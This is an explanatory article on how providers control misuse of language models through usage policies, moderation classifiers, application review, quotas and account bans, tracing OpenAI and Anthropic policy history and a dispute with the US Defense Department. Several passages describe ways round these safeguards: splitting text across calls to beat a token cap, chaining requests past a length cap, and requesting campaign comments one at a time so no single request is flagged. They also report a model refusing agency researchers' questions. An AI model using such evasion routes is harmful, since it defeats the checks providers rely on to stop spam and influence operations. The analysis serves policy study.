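# Usage policies, moderation endpoints and account enforcement as controls on the misuse of language models

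## What the controls outside the model were and how they arose

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2020, companies have sold access to such models over the internet, and their customers have used it to build chatbots, tutoring tools, games and writing assistants. Some people have used the same access for spam, fraud, harassment and malicious software. A company that wants to prevent this can retrain the model to decline certain requests. It can also write rules for customers, vet their products, scan the text that goes in and out, monitor accounts and close some of them. These latter measures are deployment-side controls, which operate around a running model without changing its trained weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

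### Who is involved, and what each control does

The provider is the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. For most of the early history, this was OpenAI. A developer is a customer who builds a product on the model, and an end user is a person who types into that product. Inworld, for example, was a developer that made virtual characters on OpenAI's models, and the people who chatted with those characters were end users. The developer's software sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back through an API (application programming interface), and the developer never holds a copy of the model.

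The roles can overlap. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so there is no developer between the provider and the end user. With an API product, the provider has an account and a contract with the developer, and may know nothing about the end user beyond the text it receives. OpenAI's early rules therefore made developers responsible for their users. When it announced its API, OpenAI (2020) warned that it would cut off applications whose guardrails were too weak to limit misuse by end users.

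The main controls are these:

- A usage policy is the binding list of what customers may not do with a model. It stops nobody by itself, but the other controls need it, because without one a reviewer or investigator has no rule to apply.
- In application review, the provider's staff examine a proposed product before the public can use it, and approve it or turn it down. OpenAI drew the line early: according to Packt's *Going live*, a product that served output to more than five people already counted as live and needed approval.
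- A moderation classifier is a separate model that scores a text for each of several kinds of prohibited content, such as hate or self-harm. A moderation endpoint is an API address at which developers can have text scored by the provider's classifier.
- Monitoring means looking at an account's traffic over time, partly by machine and partly by human investigators.
- An enforcement action is what follows when they find something: a warning, a rate limit (a cap on how fast an account may send requests), a suspension or a ban.

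### One request through a product

In a hypothetical case, a small company builds a homework helper for schoolchildren on a provider's model. Before any pupil logs in, the company has to accept the usage policy and describe the product to the provider's reviewers, who can require a safer design. In 2020, OpenAI listed the kinds of constraint it had in mind, including limits on topic and on the length of inputs and outputs, restrictions on who may log in, content filters and a human in the loop.

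When a pupil types a message, it reaches the company's own server first. There the company can check whether the pupil is logged in, whether that login has sent two hundred messages in the past hour, and whether the moderation endpoint returns a high score for self-harm. If the score is high, the company can show a helpline number without calling the model.

Otherwise the company's software adds its own instructions for the model to the message and sends both to the provider, with a key that identifies the company's account. The provider checks the key and the account's quota. If the provider has banned the company, it refuses the request, along with those of every other pupil, including pupils who did nothing wrong.

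The model then writes its answer, which depends on how the provider trained it and on the text it was given. The provider or the company can score the answer too, which is worth doing because a harmless question sometimes gets an unpleasant reply.

Monitoring examines the record of many requests together. A single request for a cheerful product review is unremarkable, but four thousand from one account in a night look like astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Checking each message separately would not reveal this pattern.

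These controls depend on the model running on the provider's servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without these checks, and the provider has no account to close.

### Thresholds and rare events

A classifier of this sort returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Someone has to choose a threshold, and texts that score above it are flagged. Recall is the share of prohibited texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are prohibited, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is prohibited.

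The base rates of harmful content are very low. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At the self-harm rate, a million prompts contain 400 that the classifier should catch. A hypothetical classifier with a respectable recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1% would flag 360 of them, along with about 10,000 of the other 999,600 prompts, so only about 3.5% of its flags would be correct. If a higher threshold cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%, about 22% of flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 120 of the 400 instead of 40.

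Even the first setting is useful if people review what it flags, since it cuts a million texts to about ten thousand. At scale, there is little alternative to this kind of filtering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports OpenAI's figure of 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, across more than 300 applications. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would have taken about 37,500 full-time readers. But if a provider automatically banned an account for each flag, most of the people it banned would be innocent, because only 3.5% of flags would be correct.

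### Staged release and the private beta, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI's first serious attempt to limit misuse of a language model was to delay the model's release, without using an API. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), but withheld the full version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. It published a 124-million-parameter version in February, one of 355 million in May and one of 774 million in August. The full model came out on 5 November 2019, as reported in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this method staged release, in which the time between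 stages was meant for monitoring and for research on harms.

During the nine months, partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own texts) to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But when OpenAI published the last version, it reported no strong evidence of actual misuse. The method had two obvious weaknesses as a control. Others could build the model themselves, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. And once OpenAI had released the weights, it had no way to respond to what people did with them.

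OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described the model in May 2020 and included a section on deliberate misuse. On 11 June, OpenAI opened the API as a private beta. It gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: the income would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and OpenAI could adjust or withdraw access if an application turned out to be harmful. OpenAI contrasted this last point with GPT-2. Its motives for using an API were therefore commercial as well as safety-related.

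OpenAI also controlled who could use its models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that OpenAI picked users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. They also noted that an API lets the provider restrict uses, watch for misuse and revoke access, but reduces transparency and concentrates power because one company decides what is allowed.

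OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021 and attributed this to progress on safeguards and to models that followed instructions better (OpenAI, 2021). The safeguards were a free content filter for developers, review of applications before launch, and monitoring for misuse. The usage policy also had to make up for weak detection. OpenAI prohibited all adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones.

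### A product with no training to refuse

The GPT-3 that OpenAI put on sale in 2020 was a base model, trained only to continue text. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more writing assignments. The request looked like a writing exercise, so the model produced others like it. Such a model may write something that reads like a refusal if the preceding text points that way, but it has had no training in which requests to decline. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

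The controls outside the model came first, and initially they provided almost all the protection against misuse. If a customer asked GPT-3 for a racist tirade, only a reviewer, a filter, a quota or an investigator might stop them. By March 2022 OpenAI claimed to have detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, for purposes including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company gave no estimate of how many it had missed.

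Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a model decline certain requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The provider first trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the provider uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the provider adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The same steps can train a model to politely refuse a request for a phishing email or to write a good one, depending on which response the people who write and rank the answers favour.

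OpenAI first applied this method to a product for a different purpose, to make the model follow customers' instructions. Early versions of the resulting model, InstructGPT, had been in beta on the API since January 2021. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced on 27 January 2022 that the new models were the default. Until then, for more than nineteen months, customers who used the default model got the base model.

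InstructGPT did not remove the need for controls outside the model. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write and rank answers for training, and these labelers put helpfulness to the user first even when a request was potentially harmful. The researchers left refusals to later work, reasoning that harm depends on context, since someone may want toxic text to train a toxicity filter. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones well, called reliable refusal an open research problem, and said it would continue to review applications, filter content and monitor for misuse.

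### The model takes a share, 2022 and 2023

On 10 August 2022 OpenAI replaced its earlier filter with the Moderation endpoint. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as checking text for sexual content, hate, violence and the promotion of self-harm. Developers could use it free of charge on anything OpenAI's API generated, but not on traffic from other companies' models.

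Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded the year before, began in 2022 by working on the model itself. In April it published work on training an assistant with human feedback to be harmless as well as helpful. In August it published a study of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model in order to find and reduce its failures. Anthropic had no model on general sale at the time, so it did not have many customers to police.

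ChatGPT, which OpenAI released free to the general public in November 2022, combined the two approaches. OpenAI (2022) had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests but warned that it would sometimes comply. It also used the Moderation endpoint to warn about or block certain unsafe content, and expected both false positives and false negatives. Application review did not obviously apply to such a product, because there was no developer to question and the end users were whoever signed up.

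OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report (OpenAI, 2023). The model had finished training in August 2022, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company then spent the months before release testing and revising both the model and the mitigations around it. The card describes a single approach that combines training the model to refuse with measures such as monitoring. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for disallowed content in the company's own tests, and presented this result alongside a system for monitoring abuse.

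The outer controls stayed in place as refusal training improved, and OpenAI later used GPT-4 to help its staff develop content policy and make moderation decisions, partly to spare human moderators some of the abusive material. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still includes usage policies, real-time classifiers and human review. By then the classifiers covered images and audio as well as text.

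## Writing a usage policy

One choice in writing a usage policy is whether to prohibit kinds of text, such as hateful or sexual writing, or kinds of activity, such as lobbying or running a dating service. Hateful text looks much the same whoever asks for it, so a classifier can search for it. But a lobbyist's letters may all be polite and accurate, and only someone who knows that the user is a lobbyist can tell that they break a rule against lobbying.

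A usage policy can prohibit a use outright or allow it if the customer meets a condition, such as having a lawyer check legal advice before a client sees it. Broad wording covers misuse that nobody foresaw but leaves customers unsure what is allowed. An itemised list is easier to apply but doesn't cover everything. The provider can also sign a contract that relaxes the general rules for one customer.

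### OpenAI's rules, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI's first usage rules covered activities. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) begins in February 2021, when the document was called "Use case guidelines" and OpenAI clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Most tweets are harmless, so this rule banned a type of product rather than harmful content. OpenAI added a section on content only in November 2021, three days before it ended its API waitlist.

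Rules about products made sense while OpenAI's staff reviewed each one before launch. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and on 15 February 2023 it merged its use-case and content rules into one policy. The merged list in *Usage policies* (2023) included malware, hateful text, political campaigning, dating apps and high-risk government decisions. Some entries were conditional. For example, a customer could offer tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it, but the entry on telling people whether they had a particular health condition made no exception for a doctor's review. Chatbots had to disclose that they were AI systems. A product that imitated a real person needed that person's consent or a label such as "parody", unless it was a chatbot of a historical public figure.

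In 2022 OpenAI also published joint best practices with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other companies that sold language models. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) quotes their advice to publish usage guidelines that prohibit "material harm", with spam, fraud and astroturfing as the examples. All three are activities rather than types of text. An innocuous advertisement, for instance, can become spam when someone mails it to a million people who never asked for it. AI21's own guidelines included a more exact rule that barred customers from letting software post output automatically on a public site where more than 100 people might see it.

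### What thirty policies prohibited in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 companies and research groups that make foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Twenty made language models, and the others worked with images, video, audio or a mixture. For each developer, he looked first in the terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any separate document that either of these made binding. The texts date from April 2024 or earlier.

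He then read every policy line by line and listed each distinct prohibited use, ending up with 127 categories. He counted "Generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" as a single category, spam. On a second pass, he scored each policy 1 for every category it contained in nearly identical words and 0 otherwise.

The policies most often named misinformation and harassment (26 each), followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children (21 each). Far fewer named political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7), plagiarism (4) or material that promotes eating disorders (4). The nine policies with rules on political content all came from startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rules.

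Klyman found that more policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and takes this as a sign that some companies respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. His own coding weakens this inference, because it shows that all 30 policies prohibited unlawful content, which covers child sexual abuse material without naming it. Much misinformation is legal, so a company that wants to ban it has to name it.

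Anthropic's policy listed the largest number of prohibited uses, with 69, followed by Cohere's and OpenAI's with 46 each. Perplexity's had 12. Among the groups that let anyone download their models' weights, Stability AI and Meta had 44 each and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had 6. These groups averaged 24.5 prohibitions against 20 for the others, which is surprising because they can hardly see what people do with a downloaded model. Klyman suggests that many of them adopt a standard licence with a long list of prohibitions, that the average leaves out those with no policy, and that it is easy to prohibit a use when nobody can enforce the prohibition. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how strict a company is.

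Klyman also measured how similar the policies were, as the share of the 127 categories on which two policies had the same mark. Categories that neither policy prohibits count as agreement, so short policies almost always score as similar. The Technology Innovation Institute's policy has 6 prohibitions and that of Together, an American startup, has 7, so the two would agree on 114 categories and score about 0.9 even if they had no prohibitions in common. Low scores are more informative. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against those of AI21, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI, so it differed from each of them on at least 51 categories. Amazon's cloud service sold models from all seven companies and would have needed to enforce several quite different sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built the means to do this.

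Some of the prohibitions protect the company's business. Six policies forbade customers to train another model on the outputs, and 16 more forbade them to build a competing service. Meta relaxed its ban in July 2024, when it let people use outputs of Llama 3.1 to improve other models. OpenAI has tightened its policy, which since 20 November 2026 has explicitly barred customers from using its models to prepare training data, labels, scores or rewards for a model meant as a substitute for its own. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, since such training can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That reason would apply equally to models that do not compete with OpenAI's, but the ban does not cover them.

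Vague or sweeping bans also prohibit useful work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses that risk bodily harm, including operating "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. Klyman points out that a robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have breached the policy. Bans on drug-related content can hinder charities that try to make drug use less dangerous, and researchers who test models for weaknesses risk losing their accounts.

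### Rules for users and rules for the model

Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern what people do with a model, from model-behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. Providers implement model-behaviour policies by training the model to refuse some requests or by filtering its output. The two kinds of policy only partly overlap. For example, companies train their models to be polite but don't forbid customers to produce rude text. Astroturfing breaks the usage policy even when no single request warrants a refusal.

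Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* states that the company's real-time safeguards may block some output, and that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the policy. For example, a security researcher who has the owner's permission to attack a system is following the policy but may still have output blocked. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, through which such researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

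Developers often use the usage policy as a specification for the model. OpenAI reduced the amount of certain policy-violating material, such as erotica, in GPT-4's training data. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for unhelpful refusals, it counted cases in which the model mistook a harmless prompt for a violation of the usage policy. A model trained to follow an overly broad rule can therefore refuse too much.

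### Later revisions

Several of the rules that Klyman recorded have since changed. OpenAI made the first change in January 2024, shortly before his cut-off date, when it deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses. According to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, the company kept a ban on developing or using weapons, and a spokesperson said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Klyman cites a report that the change was meant to make partnerships with militaries easier, and both explanations may be true. The current policy still prohibits weapons and requires customers to get OpenAI's review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose.

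OpenAI has also changed its rule on professional advice. In October 2025 it prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement, as quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI updates usage policies*. A user could read that as a ban on asking ChatGPT about their own lease. The 2026 wording applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. OpenAI has also dropped its general ban on adult content, and the list now names sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of minors.

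Anthropic's treatment of politics shows the trade-off between banning an activity and banning deceit. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, prohibited using Claude to advocate "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". On its face, this covered a student's article in favour of a cycle lane. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged complaints that the rule hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters individually.

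Anthropic has now also dropped its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, in a revision announced on 8 October that took effect on 12 November (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) says the ban could have blocked harmless work, such as translating voter guides or telling people how to correct a faulty ballot. Business Today reports that deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data remain prohibited. OpenAI still lists political campaigning and lobbying among its prohibited uses. Anthropic's rule is fairer to ordinary users but harder to enforce, because a reviewer can recognise campaign material more easily than the deceit behind it.

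Anthropic described most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. The 2024 text on weapons concentrated on making, designing and selling them. The current text also covers arming drones and software for testing or operating weapons, including targeting and fire control. Under the surveillance rules, customers may not use Claude to build or improve tools for tracking people without their consent, or to suggest whom the police should investigate, charge or arrest. The policy still permits journalism, content moderation, and fraud checks that people have agreed to.

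The conditions for high-risk uses have become more precise. The 2024 text required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in seven areas, including automatically published journalism. The current list has eleven areas, including credit, housing and immigration status, but no longer includes publishing. A person must be able to change the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the individual affected must be told that AI played a part. Some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need human review. If Claude controls a machine that could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and equipment that does not depend on the model's output must limit the machine's speed or force.

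### Exceptions by contract and the Pentagon dispute

Since at least 2024, Anthropic's policy has let the company agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI's 2026 policy allows case-by-case exceptions, which may require written terms, for approved partners. Such clauses let a provider keep a strict public rule and still serve a customer with an unusual but legitimate need. They also make the rule negotiable, which is a problem when the customer is powerful.

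In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes two exceptions that Anthropic requested. Anthropic did not want Claude used in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable, and it did not want Claude used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans because it regarded this as a violation of fundamental rights.

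The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation allowed the government to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

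Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the appeals court's view that the second statute requires only a reasonable finding of risk, not hostile intent. The two courts did not disagree about Anthropic's motives. The evidence involved both kinds of rule that Klyman separates, rules for the model's behaviour and rules for users. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a planned operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during a live operation could lead to deaths.

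That worry is reasonable for software that soldiers depend on. But a contract that states its limits in advance poses a more predictable risk than a model that refuses without warning, and treating both as grounds for exclusion discourages suppliers from stating limits at all. Seventeen former national security officials argued similarly in October, when they urged the court to reconsider. They said no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

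Anthropic has challenged the ruling. The Pentagon's stated complaint now goes beyond the two exceptions. On 20 November, Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Both restrictions are in the general policy, which the company can relax by contract.

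### Sorting one ban by where a breach shows

A usage policy can include clauses that nobody at the provider can check. An early version of Anthropic's policy covered deceptive campaigns in one line, prohibiting "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". The 2026 policy has a full section on them and another on elections. The table sorts some clauses from these two sections, as they apply to a political campaign, by where a breach would be visible.

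| Where a breach shows | What the clauses prohibit | What a reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| In a single text | False instructions on how to vote; an invented endorsement by a real candidate; code to create fake accounts | The facts about the election, and whether the text is labelled parody |
| In an account's behaviour | Many fake personas that make an opinion look popular; automated messages to voters in bulk | How many texts the account has produced, for whom, and how they resemble each other |
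| Outside the platform | Hiding who paid for a message; spreading it through outlets that pretend to be independent | Where the text appeared, under whose name, and who owns the outlets |

Even the first row can be hard to apply. A request for a statement in which a candidate promises to cut taxes could come from the candidate's speechwriter or from a forger, and the text would be the same. False voting instructions are easier to judge, because a wrong election date is wrong whoever asks for it.

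For the second row, suppose that an account asks for 300 comments on a proposed bypass, each in the voice of a different local resident. A classifier has a fair chance of detecting the campaign if the account asks for them all in one message, but if it asks for one at a time, each request looks like it came from a resident with an opinion, and only the whole series shows that it is a campaign.

The third row needs outside evidence. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* describes a commercial case that Anthropic reported in September 2026. About 70 websites posed as independent local news outlets, and Anthropic linked them to one advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The articles followed a consistent format, with three or four internal links each, and that pattern could be visible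 in the account's traffic. But the sites deceived readers by hiding their common ownership, which someone had to discover on the web. Anthropic removed the account and banned the organisation.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% included requests that violated the election rules, or about five conversations if that rate applies to the whole sample. Counting violations by conversation would catch the request for a false election date but would probably miss the bypass campaign.

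### Who is responsible

Klyman objects that usage policies move responsibility from the company that built the model to the people who use it. Meta's Llama licences require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made the business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Holding the user responsible may be fair when the user is a spammer, but it makes little sense when someone in distress asks a chatbot about suicide, since that person is unlikely to have read the policy or to be deterred by it.

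The objection holds for such users, for whom a provider needs filters and a well-trained model, but it is weaker for corporate customers. Klyman accepts that companies tend to avoid legal risk and that a policy may well limit what they do. A hospital's lawyers will read the clause on medical advice and make the software team add a doctor's review, without the provider having to detect anything.

The policy also gives the provider a contractual ground for closing an account. Under OpenAI's March 2023 terms of use, violating the usage policies was a breach of the agreement (OpenAI, 2023). Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to suspend a user if it learned that the user had violated the rules, and its current policy allows it to do so if it only suspects a violation. The lower threshold is convenient when the evidence is a pattern of traffic, but it also makes it more likely that an innocent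 user will be banned.

Licences for downloadable models are much harder to enforce because there is no account to close. The restrictions normally rest on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. He also cites an argument that the original company cannot sue someone who got the model from another licensee. Businesses will probably comply anyway to avoid the legal risk. Most individuals have no wish to do what the licence forbids, but those determined to misuse the model can ignore the licence.

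Governments have mostly asked providers to publish their rules. Under the EU's AI Act, as Klyman describes it, providers of general-purpose models must disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the models. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the US government call for public reports on appropriate and inappropriate uses. Neither requires a provider to enforce its policy, but China's measures of July 2023 require providers to respond to illegal use of their services by warning users, limiting functions or suspending users. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that providers must prohibit, including subverting state power, and Klyman found wording drawn from it in the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek.

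## Approving applications before launch

From 2020 to 2022 OpenAI required developers to submit products built on its API for review against its usage rules before launch. Until late 2021 a developer needed the company's approval twice, once to start experimenting and again to launch, and even an approved product was limited in how much text it could generate.

### From the waitlist to a live product

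During the private beta, OpenAI reviewed developers before they could experiment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Researchers applied separately, through an academic access programme. By September 2020 the programme had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI admitted very few, giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

A developer with access could build a prototype and show it to up to five users. Packt warned that anyone who exceeded that limit without approval risked losing their API key without warning, and possibly their access for good. OpenAI interpreted the rule broadly. On its forum, a developer who posted as s1 described an application that would use GPT-3 behind the scenes to help tag comments with musicians' names. No outside user would see the model's output, but OpenAI replied that this still counted as going live and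 needed a review.

Applicants filled in OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review Request form. They gave their LinkedIn profile, company and website, described the product in no more than five lines, and picked its primary use. For each feature, they had to supply a video of up to two minutes that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so that reviewers could see how the product responded. They also stated the maximum length of user input and model output, who the users would be, and what they had done to prevent misuse. OpenAI typically answered within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

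### What reviewers asked and refused

Reviewers considered whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. They gave particular weight to open-endedness because a product that turns any prompt into large amounts of text gives people OpenAI has not approved nearly everything the API offers.

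Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, explained that OpenAI judged every application case by case, so only a review could settle whether a product was allowed. The published guidelines gave a fair idea of the answer. The sample product in *Exploring GPT-3* could only answer questions from a file of prepared answers, and the guidelines counted such narrow tools as almost always approvable. Summarisers were less certain. OpenAI sometimes approved them if users could enter no more than 150 tokens, about a paragraph, and if the developer used its content filter to exclude unsafe text. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which the model reads and writes.)

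OpenAI refused to approve applications that generated tweets or Instagram posts, or that led users to believe a person was replying. It allowed chatbots only if they had a clear business purpose or clearly benefited the user. It required safeguards before approved products launched, such as rate limits, user verification or a human in the loop. Its staff also attacked some applications to look for weaknesses.

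Numerical rules were open to workarounds. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the 150-token cap applied to a user's whole text or to each API call, and came away with the impression that OpenAI might approve a tool that split a 600-token text into four calls. In jkane's thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a contributor pointed out that a user could upload a long document and get a summary by asking questions about it. An OpenAI employee told jkane that the review was about safety, so an unoriginal idea was no obstacle, and that the company tried to explain its refusals so developers could fix their products.

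The rules also changed during development. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had disallowed a product when they were halfway through building it. The developer also argued that false information from a game character harms nobody, and suspected that the ban on romantic conversation protected OpenAI's reputation more than its users. Another contributor had tested a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters and was shocked when it repeatedly said that a racist word was not racist. Reviewing only the product's description would not have revealed this, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted to see a video.

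### Quotas, rate limits and the long-form pilot

Besides rate limits, OpenAI imposed a length cap on each answer from approved products and a token quota, which capped the total text an account could process. The quota was also useful because developers had to ask OpenAI for a larger one when their products became popular. Some customers welcomed the rate limits because they also kept bills under control.

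OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to use the model to mass-produce the kind of long misleading articles that people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. It then ran a pilot in which a small number of customers generated long-form text, to find out under what conditions this was safe. In a March 2022 review, OpenAI reported that the restrictions on output had had little effect on policy violations. The company now thought that short texts might be the greater risk, because they can spread misleading material or make it look popular.

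OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, and the customers had good reason to behave because OpenAI had selected them and was studying them. The result is weak evidence of what an anonymous propagandist would have done with longer outputs. But a length cap would achieve little, because someone who wants a 2,000-token article under a 200-token cap can make ten requests and feed each answer into the next prompt.

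The cap doesn't matter for short texts. By the estimate on OpenAI's form, $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. Ignoring the cost of prompts, that is enough for about 55,000 social media posts of 30 tokens. A quota would eventually stop such a campaign, and a rate limit would slow it.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, publicly fought OpenAI over the safeguards it required. In the summer of 2020 he used a borrowed beta-testing credential to open Project December, a website where people could chat with GPT-3. Customers paid $5 to talk to ready-made characters, including a friendly one called Samantha, or to create their own from an introductory paragraph and one sample line of speech. One man simulated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. Rohrer told the podcast CodeNewbie that another user made a Lucifer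 who bargained for the user's soul.

In July 2021, the San Francisco Chronicle published a story about the use of Rohrer's GPT-3 bot to emulate a dead fiancée. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of the article the company raised concerns that people could create racist or overtly sexual characters, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). OpenAI set conditions for continued access, including an automated monitoring tool, and Rohrer refused them. He said OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of privacy.

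On 1 September Rohrer announced that OpenAI had sent Samantha's "death sentence" by email. The service switched to weaker models. Ten days later, according to Gadgets 360 (2021), he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that used it. OpenAI did not answer questions from The Register, the news site that interviewed Rohrer, so most of what is known about the dispute comes from him.

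Rohrer argued that his users were consenting adults and that no conversation is more private than one with a machine. He thought the idea of a dangerous chatbot was laughable, and said OpenAI worried that one might tell a depressed person to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. The worry about suicide was reasonable for a service that at least one person had used while grieving. Rohrer also had a point about privacy, because people tell a chatbot like his things they would not want a stranger to read, and monitoring would have exposed every user's conversations to find a few harmful ones.

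Project December was hard to review by use case because it had no single use. A reviewer could approve "chat with a character", but customers decided afterwards whether the character was Shakespeare, a dead woman or a racist. OpenAI had not always avoided companion chatbots. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reports that Replika, which makes one, was among the companies that tried the API before its launch. A reviewer can refuse a product this open-ended or require controls that operate while people are chatting, and OpenAI chose to require controls.

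The case also shows that people could get around the review. Project December had been open to the public for about a year before OpenAI intervened, and Rohrer said it had survived by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

### The retreat from prior approval

OpenAI gave up prior approval in stages over about a year. On 18 November 2021 it ended the waitlist but kept the review before launch. On 25 October 2022, according to the changelog for its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for a review decision. They could launch as soon as they had filled in a much shorter App Registration form, with a description of about two sentences and one short video. In return, they had to confirm that they complied with the policy and include in their requests an end-user ID, a code that distinguishes one user of a product from another. OpenAI dropped the registration too on 9 November, three weeks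 before it released ChatGPT, and relied on monitoring from then on.

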